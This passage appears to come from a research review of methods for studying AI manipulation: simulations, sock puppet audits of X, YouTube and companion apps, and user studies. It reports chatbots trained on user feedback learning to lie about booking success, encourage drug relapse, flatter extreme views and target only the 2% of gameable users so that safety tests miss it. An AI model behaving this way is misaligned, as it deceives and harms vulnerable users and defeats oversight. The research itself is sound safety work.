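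The measured shift in the user's state depends heavily on the baseline. Ten habit-forming items raise her probability of clicking such an item from 0.3 to 0.9, a shift of 0.6. But a feed that chose between the two kinds of item at random would have raised it to about 0.78 on average, since half of its items would have been habit-forming. Compared with that feed, the shift is only 0.12.

Real people also differ in how susceptible they are. Suppose some people gain 0.1 per exposure and everyone else gains 0.02. Over ten steps, a recommender that has to show everybody the same items benefits from habit-forming ones only if more than about 37% of people are in the susceptible group. A recommender that can tell the groups apart benefits at any share, even 2%, because it can show habit-forming items to the susceptible people and neutral items to the rest.

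### From shifting tastes to flattering chatbots

The 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, in which a long-horizon recommender scored well on engagement and badly by users' natural preferences, is a more elaborate version of this toy. One can picture each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, with everyone starting near 130°. A user with preferences u chose item x with a probability proportional to

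(share of x in the list) × e^(β × x·u)

where β measures how consistently she picks what suits her. The researchers made β depend on where her tastes lay, with a low peak at 80° and a higher one at 270°. Users near a peak choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also adjusted their tastes towards what they expected the feed to offer, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. That rule does the job of the 0.1 in the toy.

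The long-horizon recommender drove users' tastes into one region of the circle, and the short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers had set up the peaks to reward this, so the direction of the result isn't surprising.

Their second test is more informative. A platform doesn't know the rule by which its users' tastes change, so the researchers hid the rule and checked how well their trained model did without it. Valued by natural preferences, the long-horizon recommender's items had a true total of −1.09, but the model estimated 2.05. For the recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences, the true total was 4.57 and the model estimated 3.88. The model got one sign wrong but ranked the two systems correctly, which may be enough for a company choosing between them. Only a simulation allows this check, because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences.

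Two years later, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) replaced the equations with language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, a language model predicted how the users would rate the replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used four settings, with conversations of one or two exchanges.

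| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a technical error that the user couldn't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | Advice that led to the act, which users then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
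| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The original chatbot showed almost none of the harmful behaviour in most settings, but the behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

Williams and Carroll's team first assumed that all users rewarded such replies, which is implausible for therapy. They then split the therapy users into a "gameable" group, whose background implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and an independent group that did not reward harmful support. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with everyone else. This result resembles the toy recommender's 2% case, except that here the system found the susceptible users by itself.

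Given this result, the simulated users no longer need to be typical. Williams and colleagues argue that their findings matter as long as a small minority of real users gives ratings of this kind, which is easy to believe. It is less certain that a real product could identify those users. The simulated users came with a description of their character, while a real chatbot would have to rely on past conversations or stored memories. The researchers report that the result held without an explicit statement that the gameable users were gullible, which partly addresses this concern, but real users may give weaker clues.

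They also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing in safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave the trained chatbots about the same scores as before, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores showed no difference. A test can't detect how a chatbot treats vulnerable people unless it includes them.

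The experiment has clear limits. The researchers call the feedback in the risky-advice setting unrealistic. Attempts to train over as many as ten exchanges were unstable and didn't produce notably more harm, which shows that a weak training method may fail to exploit the incentive a longer horizon adds. No real people took part. Retraining and redeploying the chatbot on real people's ratings would have been costly, and hard to defend ethically in a setting about drug use. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do harmful things occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback. Those cases are consistent with the experiment's results, but a few cases can't show that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour.

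### When one model tries to influence another

Telling a model to manipulate takes far fewer resources than training it to. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) instructed AI agents to lead simulated users towards poor decisions. The agents used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. In one scenario, a man was considering whether to report unethical behaviour at work. The agent built rapport by complimenting his father, argued for a different course, and finally assured him that its advice was in his interest, mentioning his love of Formula 1 and his dog Barnaby.

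The researchers also compared agents that planned a strategy beforehand with agents that didn't. Simulated users complied more often with the planners and rejected their advice less often, yet the planners scored lower on measures meant to detect manipulation. If the same is true with people, counting obvious cues would miss the more effective agents. This hypothesis is worth testing in a lab user study, but the simulation is weak evidence about people because the simulated users' compliance shows only how a language model continues a story about someone under pressure. The model may give in because its persona seems like someone who would, or because its training made it agreeable.

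### Do simulated users behave like people?

A simulated user can be too stubborn or too compliant overall, but this error partly cancels out when researchers compare two versions of a system. A simulated user can also react too much or too little to what the system does, and this error doesn't cancel out, because the reaction is the effect researchers want to measure.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. It compared the user's actual next message with one that a simulator wrote from the same point. The table shows how often real and simulated users pushed back.

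| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The Claude rows come from a sample of only 200 conversations, in which real users pushed back after about 21% of challenges and 9% of endorsements. Luna pushed back equally often whichever stance the assistant took. But 21.2% of its replies after a challenge said the assistant had misread the request, compared with 3.5% after an endorsement. In a sample of 40 replies claiming a misreading, about half just insisted on the request in other words, so the table probably understates Luna's resistance to challenges. Opus reacted to the assistant's stance somewhat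 more than people did, but it also pushed back more than twice as often. So one can't judge a simulator by its general level of resistance, or assume that two simulators share a fault.

Luna's pushback depended much more than real users' did on whether the assistant seemed to be right. Luna objected 16% of the time when the assistant endorsed a correct belief and 58% of the time when the belief was wrong, although it was supposed to be playing the person who held that belief. For real users, the rates were 7% and 12%. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna explained what was wrong with it.

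This could seriously distort manipulation research. A simulated user that checks facts like an expert would resist false claims that might fool a person, and a study that relied on it would make a lying system look safer than it is. The simulated user might be less resistant to tactics built from true statements, so the study could also rank the tactics in the wrong order. Huang told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to respond to whether the assistant agreed. Luna then objected to 41% of endorsements of wrong beliefs, down from 57% but still far above the human rate. Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations didn't make it more sensitive to the assistant's stance.

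The study also has weaknesses. Language models labelled the stances and replies, Huang added the analysis of correctness afterwards, and he didn't randomise what the assistant said.

**Prompt wording** can change a simulated choice as much as the factor being studied. Mohammadi (2024) asked four models to choose between a slow flight for $200 and a fast one for $350 in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, which has since been updated with models from 2026. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised one model's probability of choosing the cheap flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more likely choice. Adding five blank lines lowered another model's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Telling that second model it was a consumer brought its probability close to 0.5.

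He also tested a mild sales tactic. Writing that the flight "costs only $200" made the first model more likely to choose it. But when Mohammadi repeated the test across 1,024 equivalent wordings of the question, the word "only" raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. A researcher who tried just one wording could have reported that the tactic works or that it backfires, depending on the wording. Running the same prompt a thousand times wouldn't reveal the problem, so researchers have to vary the wording and treat it as another source of uncertainty alongside the personas.

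The persona also affects what simulated users do, as intended. Zhu and colleagues simulated how four kinds of specialist would review a patient for a clinical trial, and found an association of 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a specialist's profession and what they checked first. Without the persona descriptions, the association fell to 0.06. The first figure is suspiciously high. Real pharmacists probably disagree with each other more than the simulated ones did, though nobody ran the same test on real ones.

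**Too little variation** is therefore a common worry. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which simulated answers had plausible averages but a distorted spread, and personas became caricatures of their group. Huang's simulators never changed the subject, whereas real users did so in 6 to 10% of cases, though his prompt may have discouraged the simulators from doing it. Manipulation may mostly harm unusual people, such as someone who is isolated and trusts one chatbot completely. A simulation that produces only average users will miss such people. It will also underestimate the standard deviation, so anyone who uses the simulated data to plan a study with real people will recruit too few participants.

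*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) provides a more encouraging comparison. It inserted manipulative design features into real shopping and travel websites, and gave the same kinds of task to 29 people and five AI agents that can operate a browser. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing buttons and fake social proof more than 85% of the time. The match is rough because only 29 people took part, and the agents were completing tasks rather than imitating people. Still, it suggests that simulated users could help researchers choose which website features to test with people, even if they can't predict how many people each feature will affect.

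How much validation a study needs depends on its purpose. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) distinguishes between simulating behaviour, predicting it and using AI as part of an experiment's infrastructure, and calls for different validation in each case. A team that wants to predict how far a chatbot will shift people's beliefs should first check that its simulated users reproduce a known human result, including the difference between conditions. Much less validation is needed if the team only wants to find unclear questions before recruiting participants, which is how Hazra and colleagues use simulated participants. If four personas interpret a survey question in four incompatible ways, the question needs rewriting, even if none of the personas is realistic.

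### Showing that something is possible

Researchers who simulated recommender systems debated these issues before language models could simulate users. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared four simulations of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. In two, the recommender caused the narrowing. In the other two, users' own behaviour caused it, and in one of those the recommender prevented some of it. The four studies defined narrowing differently and used different models of users and items, so it was impossible to tell which difference explained the conflicting results.

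They then tried to reproduce one of the four, a 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues. It took months. The original study measured whether a recommender makes similar users behave more alike than an ideal recommender would. It treated two users as similar if the algorithm's current picture of them was similar. Winecoff and colleagues first assumed that similarity meant similar true preferences, a change of one line among hundreds. With the original definition, every recommender made people more alike than the ideal one did. With theirs, two of the main algorithms made people less alike. They averaged each result over 400 runs, so chance doesn't explain the reversal. (The team behind *T-RECS* (2021), an open tool for such simulations, repeated the 2018 study with the same number of runs. Shared tools at least make a line like this easier to find.)

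The standard reply is that a simulation can show that a mechanism is possible without estimating its size. Winecoff and colleagues accept this for simulations that test a theory. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which resembles no real city but shows that a single preference about one's neighbours is enough to divide a town. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) also defends simulations, arguing that real platforms differ in too many ways at once, whereas a simulation can change one feature and hold the others fixed, though how to validate such simulations remains an open problem.

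The reply is right, but researchers can show that almost anything is possible if they can assume any users they like. The toy recommender shows that promoting habit-forming items can benefit a recommender, and anyone could build another toy in which it doesn't. Such a demonstration is interesting when it needs only weak assumptions, or when the researchers didn't build the outcome in. By that standard, the 2% result of Williams and colleagues is stronger than their result with users who all reward bad advice, because it assumes less about the users and the chatbot had to learn whom to target.

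*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) argues that failure in simulation is strong evidence of failure in the real world, even though good performance in simulation is no reason to expect good performance outside it. This seems most useful for testing safeguards. If filtering the training data doesn't stop a small chatbot from misleading simulated travellers, a company has little reason to trust the same filter with a larger model and real customers. But a system's failure to manipulate simulated users isn't strong evidence that it would fail with real ones, because the simulated users may have been too good at checking facts.

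### What it costs

Suppose a team wants 1,000 dialogues between a chatbot and a simulated user, each with 20 messages of 200 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge). The models write

1,000 × 20 × 200 = 4 million output tokens

They also reread the conversation before each message. The first message has nothing before it and the last has 19 messages, which adds up to 190 messages per dialogue:

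1,000 × 190 × 200 = 38 million input tokens

At example prices of $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens, the total is $40 + $76 = $116. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so a real budget should use the provider's current prices.

The models' input costs more in total than their output, and the input cost grows faster as dialogues get longer. Doubling the dialogues to 40 messages would more than triple the total cost, to $392. Including a persona and instructions of 500 tokens in the input for every message would add $20 to the original budget. Reasoning models usually produce extra tokens that the provider bills as output, and 500 of those per message would add another $100. However, many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.

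Even so, the checks are likely to be the main expense. Testing ten prompt wordings with three models for the simulated user makes 30 versions of the study, which cost $3,480 at $116 each. A team with a fixed budget would do better to run fewer dialogues per version than to skip the checks. Training a system is a larger job. Williams and colleagues used 128,000 different opening situations and repeated rounds of conversation.

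### Low risk to people, and a hazard in publishing

Lab simulation studies have no human participants who could be harmed, so they are well suited to studying tactics that no ethics board should allow on volunteers, such as encouraging someone to start using drugs again. They still carry smaller risks. Personas based on real people's messages or survey answers can expose private information, and staff who read the transcripts may find them distressing.

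Publication creates the larger hazard. A study that searches for effective tactics may produce a tested prompt, a ranking of approaches or a trained model that someone else can use on real people. These are more useful to a fraudster if the simulated users respond as real people would. Unrealistic simulated users offer only a little protection, because a fraudster can try ten tactics on real victims and keep the one that works.

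Williams and colleagues released their code. In their ethics statement, they argue that they combined existing techniques in an obvious way and that any company interested in optimising for user feedback could have done the same. They also say they hope to discourage the practice. This is a reasonable case for publishing a method that companies can already build, and publication lets others check the work. The case is less convincing for publishing a list of the messages that worked best on lonely users, which would help manipulators more than reviewers.

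Before starting a study, a team can decide what it will release. Others can usually judge the finding from the user model, the reward, the baselines and the rates for each type of tactic. The team can share the most effective prompts and the weights of a model trained to manipulate with researchers who ask for them and explain why they need them. If the study reveals a weakness in a particular company's model, the team should tell the company first and give it time to respond.

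## Sock puppet audits: deployed system, simulated users

In a sock puppet audit, simulated users like those in a lab simulation study use a real product. The method's name goes back at least to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 paper by Christian Sandvig and colleagues on ways to detect discrimination by internet platforms. "Sock puppet" is internet slang for a false online identity. The idea is older than the name. For example, researchers had long sent pairs of applicants who differed only in race to the same landlord and compared the answers.

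The design suits questions about propensity. An audit could find out, without the company's help, whether a companion app pleads more with a lonely 15-year-old than with a cheerful 40-year-old, but not whether the pleading works.

### The procedure

An audit of YouTube shows the basic steps. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) asked whether the buttons for rejecting recommendations do anything. Each simulated user watched 40 videos on one topic, such as criticism of religion, until the topic took up part of its homepage. It then repeated a single action, such as clicking "Not interested", while control accounts only refreshed the page. "Not interested" worked best and removed 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average. (In a survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed.)

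An audit of manipulation can follow the same pattern:

1. **Define the personas.** Write down who each simulated user is and, separately, how it behaves. The rule for behaviour matters as much as the biography.
2. **Create the accounts.** Decide which facts the platform will see, such as a birth date, a name or a location. If a persona says in the chat that she is 15 but her account says she is 30, the audit tests whether the app notices a child, and says little about what it offers to declared teenagers.
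3. **Build a history**, because many systems treat a new account differently from one they know.
4. **Vary one attribute or action** and keep everything else the same.
5. **Record everything the system shows**, including what the account ignores, with the date and the version of the app.
6. **Repeat the measurement over days or weeks.**
7. **Run identical duplicates** of every account, to learn how much the results vary by chance.

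### Measuring the noise

The last step is easy to skip, but skipping it can lead to finding an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose half of the accounts declare an age of 16 and the other half an age of 40. Two accounts with the same declared age share only 70% of their recommendations, because recommendations depend partly on chance, timing and whatever the platform is testing. Two accounts with different declared ages share 55%, so age accounts for a difference of 70 − 55 = 15 percentage points. An auditor who compared only accounts with different ages would attribute to age the full 45% that they don't share, including the 30 points that also differ between accounts of the same age.

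One pair of duplicates isn't enough to establish the 70%. With 20 accounts in each group, there are 190 same-age pairs per group and 400 mixed pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each account appears in many of them. A simple test is to shuffle the age labels among the 40 accounts, recalculate the gap and repeat 1,000 times. If only 8 of the shuffles produce a gap of 15 points or more, chance is a poor explanation.

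Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, repeated their runs for this reason, an average of 2.6 times per viewing history. Chatbots are just as variable. A chatbot can respond to the same goodbye with a plea to stay in one conversation and a cheerful "see you" in another, so a single conversation per persona shows very little.

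### Language-model agents on X

Older sock puppets mostly followed scripts, which made them inexpensive to run but unlike people in their behaviour. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had a language model choose each account's actions instead. They wrote 14 personas, with demographic details drawn from US census data and political views from a typology by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. GPT-4o read each post on X in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

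The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each had eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and half on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The plan was for 1,120 accounts, 80 per persona. The abstract gives this as the number deployed, but according to an appendix, only 826 passed X's verification. These were active for 13 days on average and together recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

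The main measure compares how common a type of post is in the two feeds:

amplification = (share of For You ÷ share of Following − 1) × 100%

An asterisk in the table marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
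| Politically right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Politically left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

These are relative changes. Toxic posts went from 3.9% to about 5.4% of what the accounts saw, while political posts went from 38% to about 43%, a smaller relative increase but a larger number of added posts. The split by politics is based on eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, regardless of how many accounts each persona had. Morosini and colleagues account for this in their confidence intervals, and the 80.3% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 110%.

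The second half of the audit varied the profile information available to X. Within each persona, a quarter of the accounts kept the original profile, and the others had one fact changed: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the IP address. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same across these accounts. This separates X's response to a declared age from its response to how older people behave, which studies of real users can hardly do.

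Averaged over the personas, the profile made little difference. Two of 18 estimates were significant, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and the effects pointed in different directions. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory, which seems right. One of the 14 location changes was from California to California. Since the researchers matched internet addresses only by state, X should have detected no change. Those accounts were therefore duplicates, and any apparent effect of their location would be noise.

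The comparison of feeds has weaknesses too. The Following feed isn't a neutral baseline, because the agents chose whom to follow from X's list of suggestions and then followed only 13 more accounts in total. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts they didn't follow, so the figures mix the effect of ranking with the effect of a larger pool of posts. The agents' accounts were all new, and the month was unusual.

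The agents also opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked 6%, which is probably not how most people read X. Morosini and colleagues argue that the agents only need to behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalisation, since a constant bias cancels out between accounts with the same persona. That defence works for the comparison of profiles but less well for the table above, and they accept that the agents' habits may have influenced the amount of amplification.

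### Personas in consumer chatbots

The most relevant recent audit of chatbots, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), concerns people in a suicidal crisis. Liao, Lim and colleagues, who worked mainly at Singapore's media and technology regulator, wrote six personas, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. Each persona had two versions, one with passive suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. A language model played the personas in 20-turn conversations with eight products or characters, through their public interfaces. It held ten conversations for each combination of persona version and product or character, 960 in total.

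GPT-5.4 then labelled every reply, choosing from nine red flags, such as validating harmful beliefs, inducing shame, or displacing human connection, and seven green flags, such as encouraging contact with other people. A reply could get several flags. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five red flags.

| Product | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
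| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

In conversations with simulated teenagers who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 red flags per conversation, compared with 4.2 for the general chatbots. A chatbot could recognise the danger and still respond unsafely. Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still ranked near the top for red flags.

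Some of these flags, such as shaming a user or drawing her away from her friends, could count as manipulation, but others, such as handing out dangerous information, do not. An audit of manipulation could keep the personas and replace the scoring scheme with a list of manipulative cues.

The scoring also needs more checking. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the labels, but that doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour some providers, and GPT-5.4 is made by OpenAI, whose chatbot came second. Two of the six experts disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the label that rose most in companion apps between the two stages of crisis, from 2.0 to 5.8 per conversation. The team revised the scheme after the review.

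One scoring rule complicates the comparison between stages. A chatbot that misses a single message about a plan or an attempt can't get the top score for recognising risk. Such messages belong to the second stage, planning, so the top score is harder to get there. For the Character.AI characters, full recognition fell from 62–88% of conversations in the first stage to 17–28% in the second, and the rule may explain part of that fall.

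*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) also audited Replika, using a program that checked whether each simulated message was in character before sending it. It found that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when a persona with an eating disorder talked about compensating for food. At the 15.2% rate, a 20-turn conversation would contain about three harmful replies, whereas Liao and colleagues counted an average of 12 red flags for the same app. The two audits used different personas, definitions and units.

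### An app is more than its model

A chatbot is much easier to test through its provider's programming interface (API), which lets software send messages straight to the model. But people use the app, which may add hidden instructions, filters, a memory of past chats and an age check.

A chatbot's instructions alone can change an audit's results a lot. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots through APIs. Without added instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks that applied. Adding a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first reduced this to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the prompt. The prompt also changed which chatbots ranked first and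 last.

An API test therefore cannot replace an audit of the app. If researchers give the model no instructions, they are testing a product that hardly any teenager uses. If they write their own instructions, the test becomes a lab simulation study.

One advantage of the API is that researchers can copy a conversation and continue it in two ways. Mock and colleagues did this at the point where the chatbot suggested outside help. Failures involving emotional dependence were 17.6 points higher when the teenager declined the help than when she accepted it. With the safety prompt, the difference was 1.6 points. In an app, researchers usually have to start again from the first message, and the two conversations will already differ by the time they reach that point. A team could look for problems through the API, where tests are cheap, and then rerun the most important tests in the app.

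### The dispute over YouTube

For years, studies of YouTube seemed to contradict each other. Automated audits found that accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with more partisan or conspiratorial videos. Studies of real people's browsing found that viewers mostly reached extreme videos by other routes, such as links on other websites.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) shows how both findings can be true. It uses a toy model with 600 users, 600 items and five political topics, in which the recommender suggests what similar users have chosen. If a new user starts with one far-right item and then picks at random from the suggestions, the far-right share of the suggestions rises from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. If users pick according to their tastes, they don't choose extreme items more often than they would without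 a recommender. Most users skip these items, and the recommender learns from that. This happens because the items are niche, so it could also happen with other niche topics, such as videos about Japanese carpentry.

This is a simulation, and its designers claim only that it offers a possible explanation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested the question on YouTube itself. They used 125 viewing histories from a panel of American internet users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched, while the other three each followed a rule, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

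In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) defended audits with trained accounts as a middle way. They argued that these accounts trigger the same feedback loop as real users, and that any drift must come from the recommender because the accounts have no preferences of their own. This is a good argument about drift, but whether the recommender makes a person's viewing more extreme depends on what she would have watched otherwise, and an account without preferences can't provide that comparison.

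The real histories don't quite supply it either. A person may have watched those videos because YouTube had been suggesting similar ones for months, and this method would count the result as her own preference. The bots also tested YouTube after it had changed its algorithm in 2019, so some of the earlier alarm may have been justified at the time. (Horta Ribeiro and West also worked on the study with the bots, so the two papers aren't independent.)

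Researchers who audit a system for manipulation also have to choose how their simulated users behave. A simulated user that goes along with everything shows what the system offers someone who doesn't resist, and some real users may behave this way. One that copies recorded behaviour gives a better idea of what typical users see. It seems worth running both and reporting the results separately. Neither kind of simulated user has beliefs that could change, so even a perfect audit of X couldn't show whether the extra toxic posts made anyone angrier.

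### Detection and moving targets

Platforms try to find and remove fake accounts. To avoid detection, Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses, started sessions at random times, created the accounts gradually and gave each one an internet address in the right state. They still lost about a quarter of the planned accounts before the study started. Later losses are a bigger problem, because if X had suspended more accounts in one group than another, the remaining accounts would no longer have been comparable. The researchers found no significant difference in how long accounts in each group stayed active.

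A platform could also detect a fake account and, without blocking it, show it different content. The audit would then measure how the platform treats suspected bots. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing the feeds of a few fake accounts with those of real volunteers.

The system may also change during an audit. Companion apps often get updates without a public version number. If a team tests the adult personas in May and the teenage ones in June, an update in between will look like an effect of age. All groups should therefore run at the same time. A few control accounts that do the same thing throughout also help, since a sudden jump in their results suggests that the system changed. The findings will still go out of date. Liu and colleagues collected their data in August 2022 and warn that the buttons may have changed since.

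### The legal risk

Carroll and colleagues rated legality as a severe problem for this design in 2023. In the United States, it is really three problems.

Sock puppet audits can breach a contract, because many platforms' terms of service forbid false accounts and automated use. A company can close the accounts or sue. In 2022, a court found that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's terms, partly through contractors who used false profiles. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts for its research. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, and X appealed. Even a failed lawsuit can cost a small group more than the audit did.

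**Computer-crime law.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and it was long unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes how the legal risk to researchers has shrunk. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and the Department of Justice adopted a policy in 2022 against charging people for good-faith security research. The department also said that using a pseudonym against a site's rules isn't enough for a charge. But the department can withdraw its policy, and a study of guilt appeals may not count as security research.

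Morosini and colleagues overstate another case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, when they cite it as having allowed researchers to violate terms of service. (This is the same Sandvig who wrote about audits in 2014.) The case was about criminal liability, and it didn't stop companies from enforcing their terms. The team also worked with a law clinic, which is probably the better precedent for other researchers to follow.

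**Fraud.** Xiao and colleagues argue that researchers have overlooked the legal risk of fraud. Wire fraud is broadly a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over an electronic network, and sock puppets are designed to deceive. In earlier work on phishing, researchers argued that they are safe because they don't intend to benefit from the deception, but Xiao and colleagues consider the question far from settled. The question arose while they were planning a study of online age checks, which would have involved false information and identity documents. An audit with teenage personas could face the same checks. Showing an altered identity card is much more serious than typing in a false birth date, and may be a crime in itself.

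Existing protections are a patchwork of court decisions and prosecutors' policies. Xiao and colleagues point to a 2024 proposal by Longpre and others to give researchers who examine AI systems both legal protection and technical access. To cover a sock puppet audit, that legal protection would have to apply to contract and fraud claims as well as computer-crime law. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets some researchers request data without using false accounts. The law changes often, so a team should get current legal advice before creating any accounts.

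### What it costs, and who might be on the other end

Audits take a lot of time, and language models account for relatively little of the budget. GPT-4o made about 243,000 decisions in the audit of X. If each one took 800 input tokens and 100 output tokens, they would cost about $630 at the example prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens. If every session ran as planned, the audit involved about 13,000 hours of browsing. Each account also had its own email inbox and IP address. The YouTube bots watched about 641,000 minutes of video, or 445 days, which would take 50 browsers running at once about nine days. Most of the money probably goes to the engineers who keep the system running when the platform changes a button or locks an account.

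Carroll and colleagues rate the ethical difficulty of sock puppet audits as low, which seems fair for an account that talks only to a chatbot. But some companies have staff who review conversations that suggest danger, so hundreds of simulated suicidal teenagers could take attention away from a real one. Researchers can limit this risk by running no more conversations than they need and finding out beforehand whether the app alerts a human.

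Sock puppet audits on social media can affect real users. Morosini and colleagues didn't let their agents post or reply, but the agents still liked posts about 14,000 times in the weeks after an election. That is a tiny number for X, though it might matter to a small account that suddenly received likes from fake users. Letting agents post would make the audit more realistic, but people who argued with them would become participants in the study without agreeing to it. The researchers recognise that such an audit would need much stricter ethical review.

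## Lab user studies: simulated system, real people

Researchers need real people to find out whether an app's pleas work. In a lab user study, they recruit participants and build or configure the system themselves. Despite the name, many of these studies run online, often in participants' own browsers.

Researchers randomly assign each participant to a version of the system, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the version. But the researchers also invent the situation, and they have to mislead participants to study covert influence.

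### The procedure

1. **Recruit.** Decide which people the result should apply to, and which people the study must turn away for their own safety. Many teams use Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research.
2. **Obtain consent.** Tell people what they will do, how long it takes, what it pays and that they can leave at any time. Studies of covert influence usually leave out the system's goal at this point.
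3. **Measure beliefs** before the conversation, ideally among questions on other topics, so that the important one doesn't stand out.
4. **Randomise.** After the first rating, let software assign each person to a version of the system or to the baseline.
5. **Hold the conversation.** Set a minimum length and keep the full log.
6. **Measure beliefs and behaviour.** Repeat the same rating, then offer a choice that costs the participant something.
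7. **Debrief.** Reveal the system's goal, explain why the study hid it and correct anything false.
8. **Follow up** days or weeks later, to see whether the effect lasted and whether the debriefing removed it.

A pilot can show whether the system behaves as intended. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal on 12 volunteers. The chatbot was often so pushy that people saw through it, so the team made it subtler for the main experiment. A system can also fail to carry out a tactic. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) planned manipulative moves for particular points in a conversation and had human coders check whether they appeared. The coders' judgements mostly, but not always, matched the plan.

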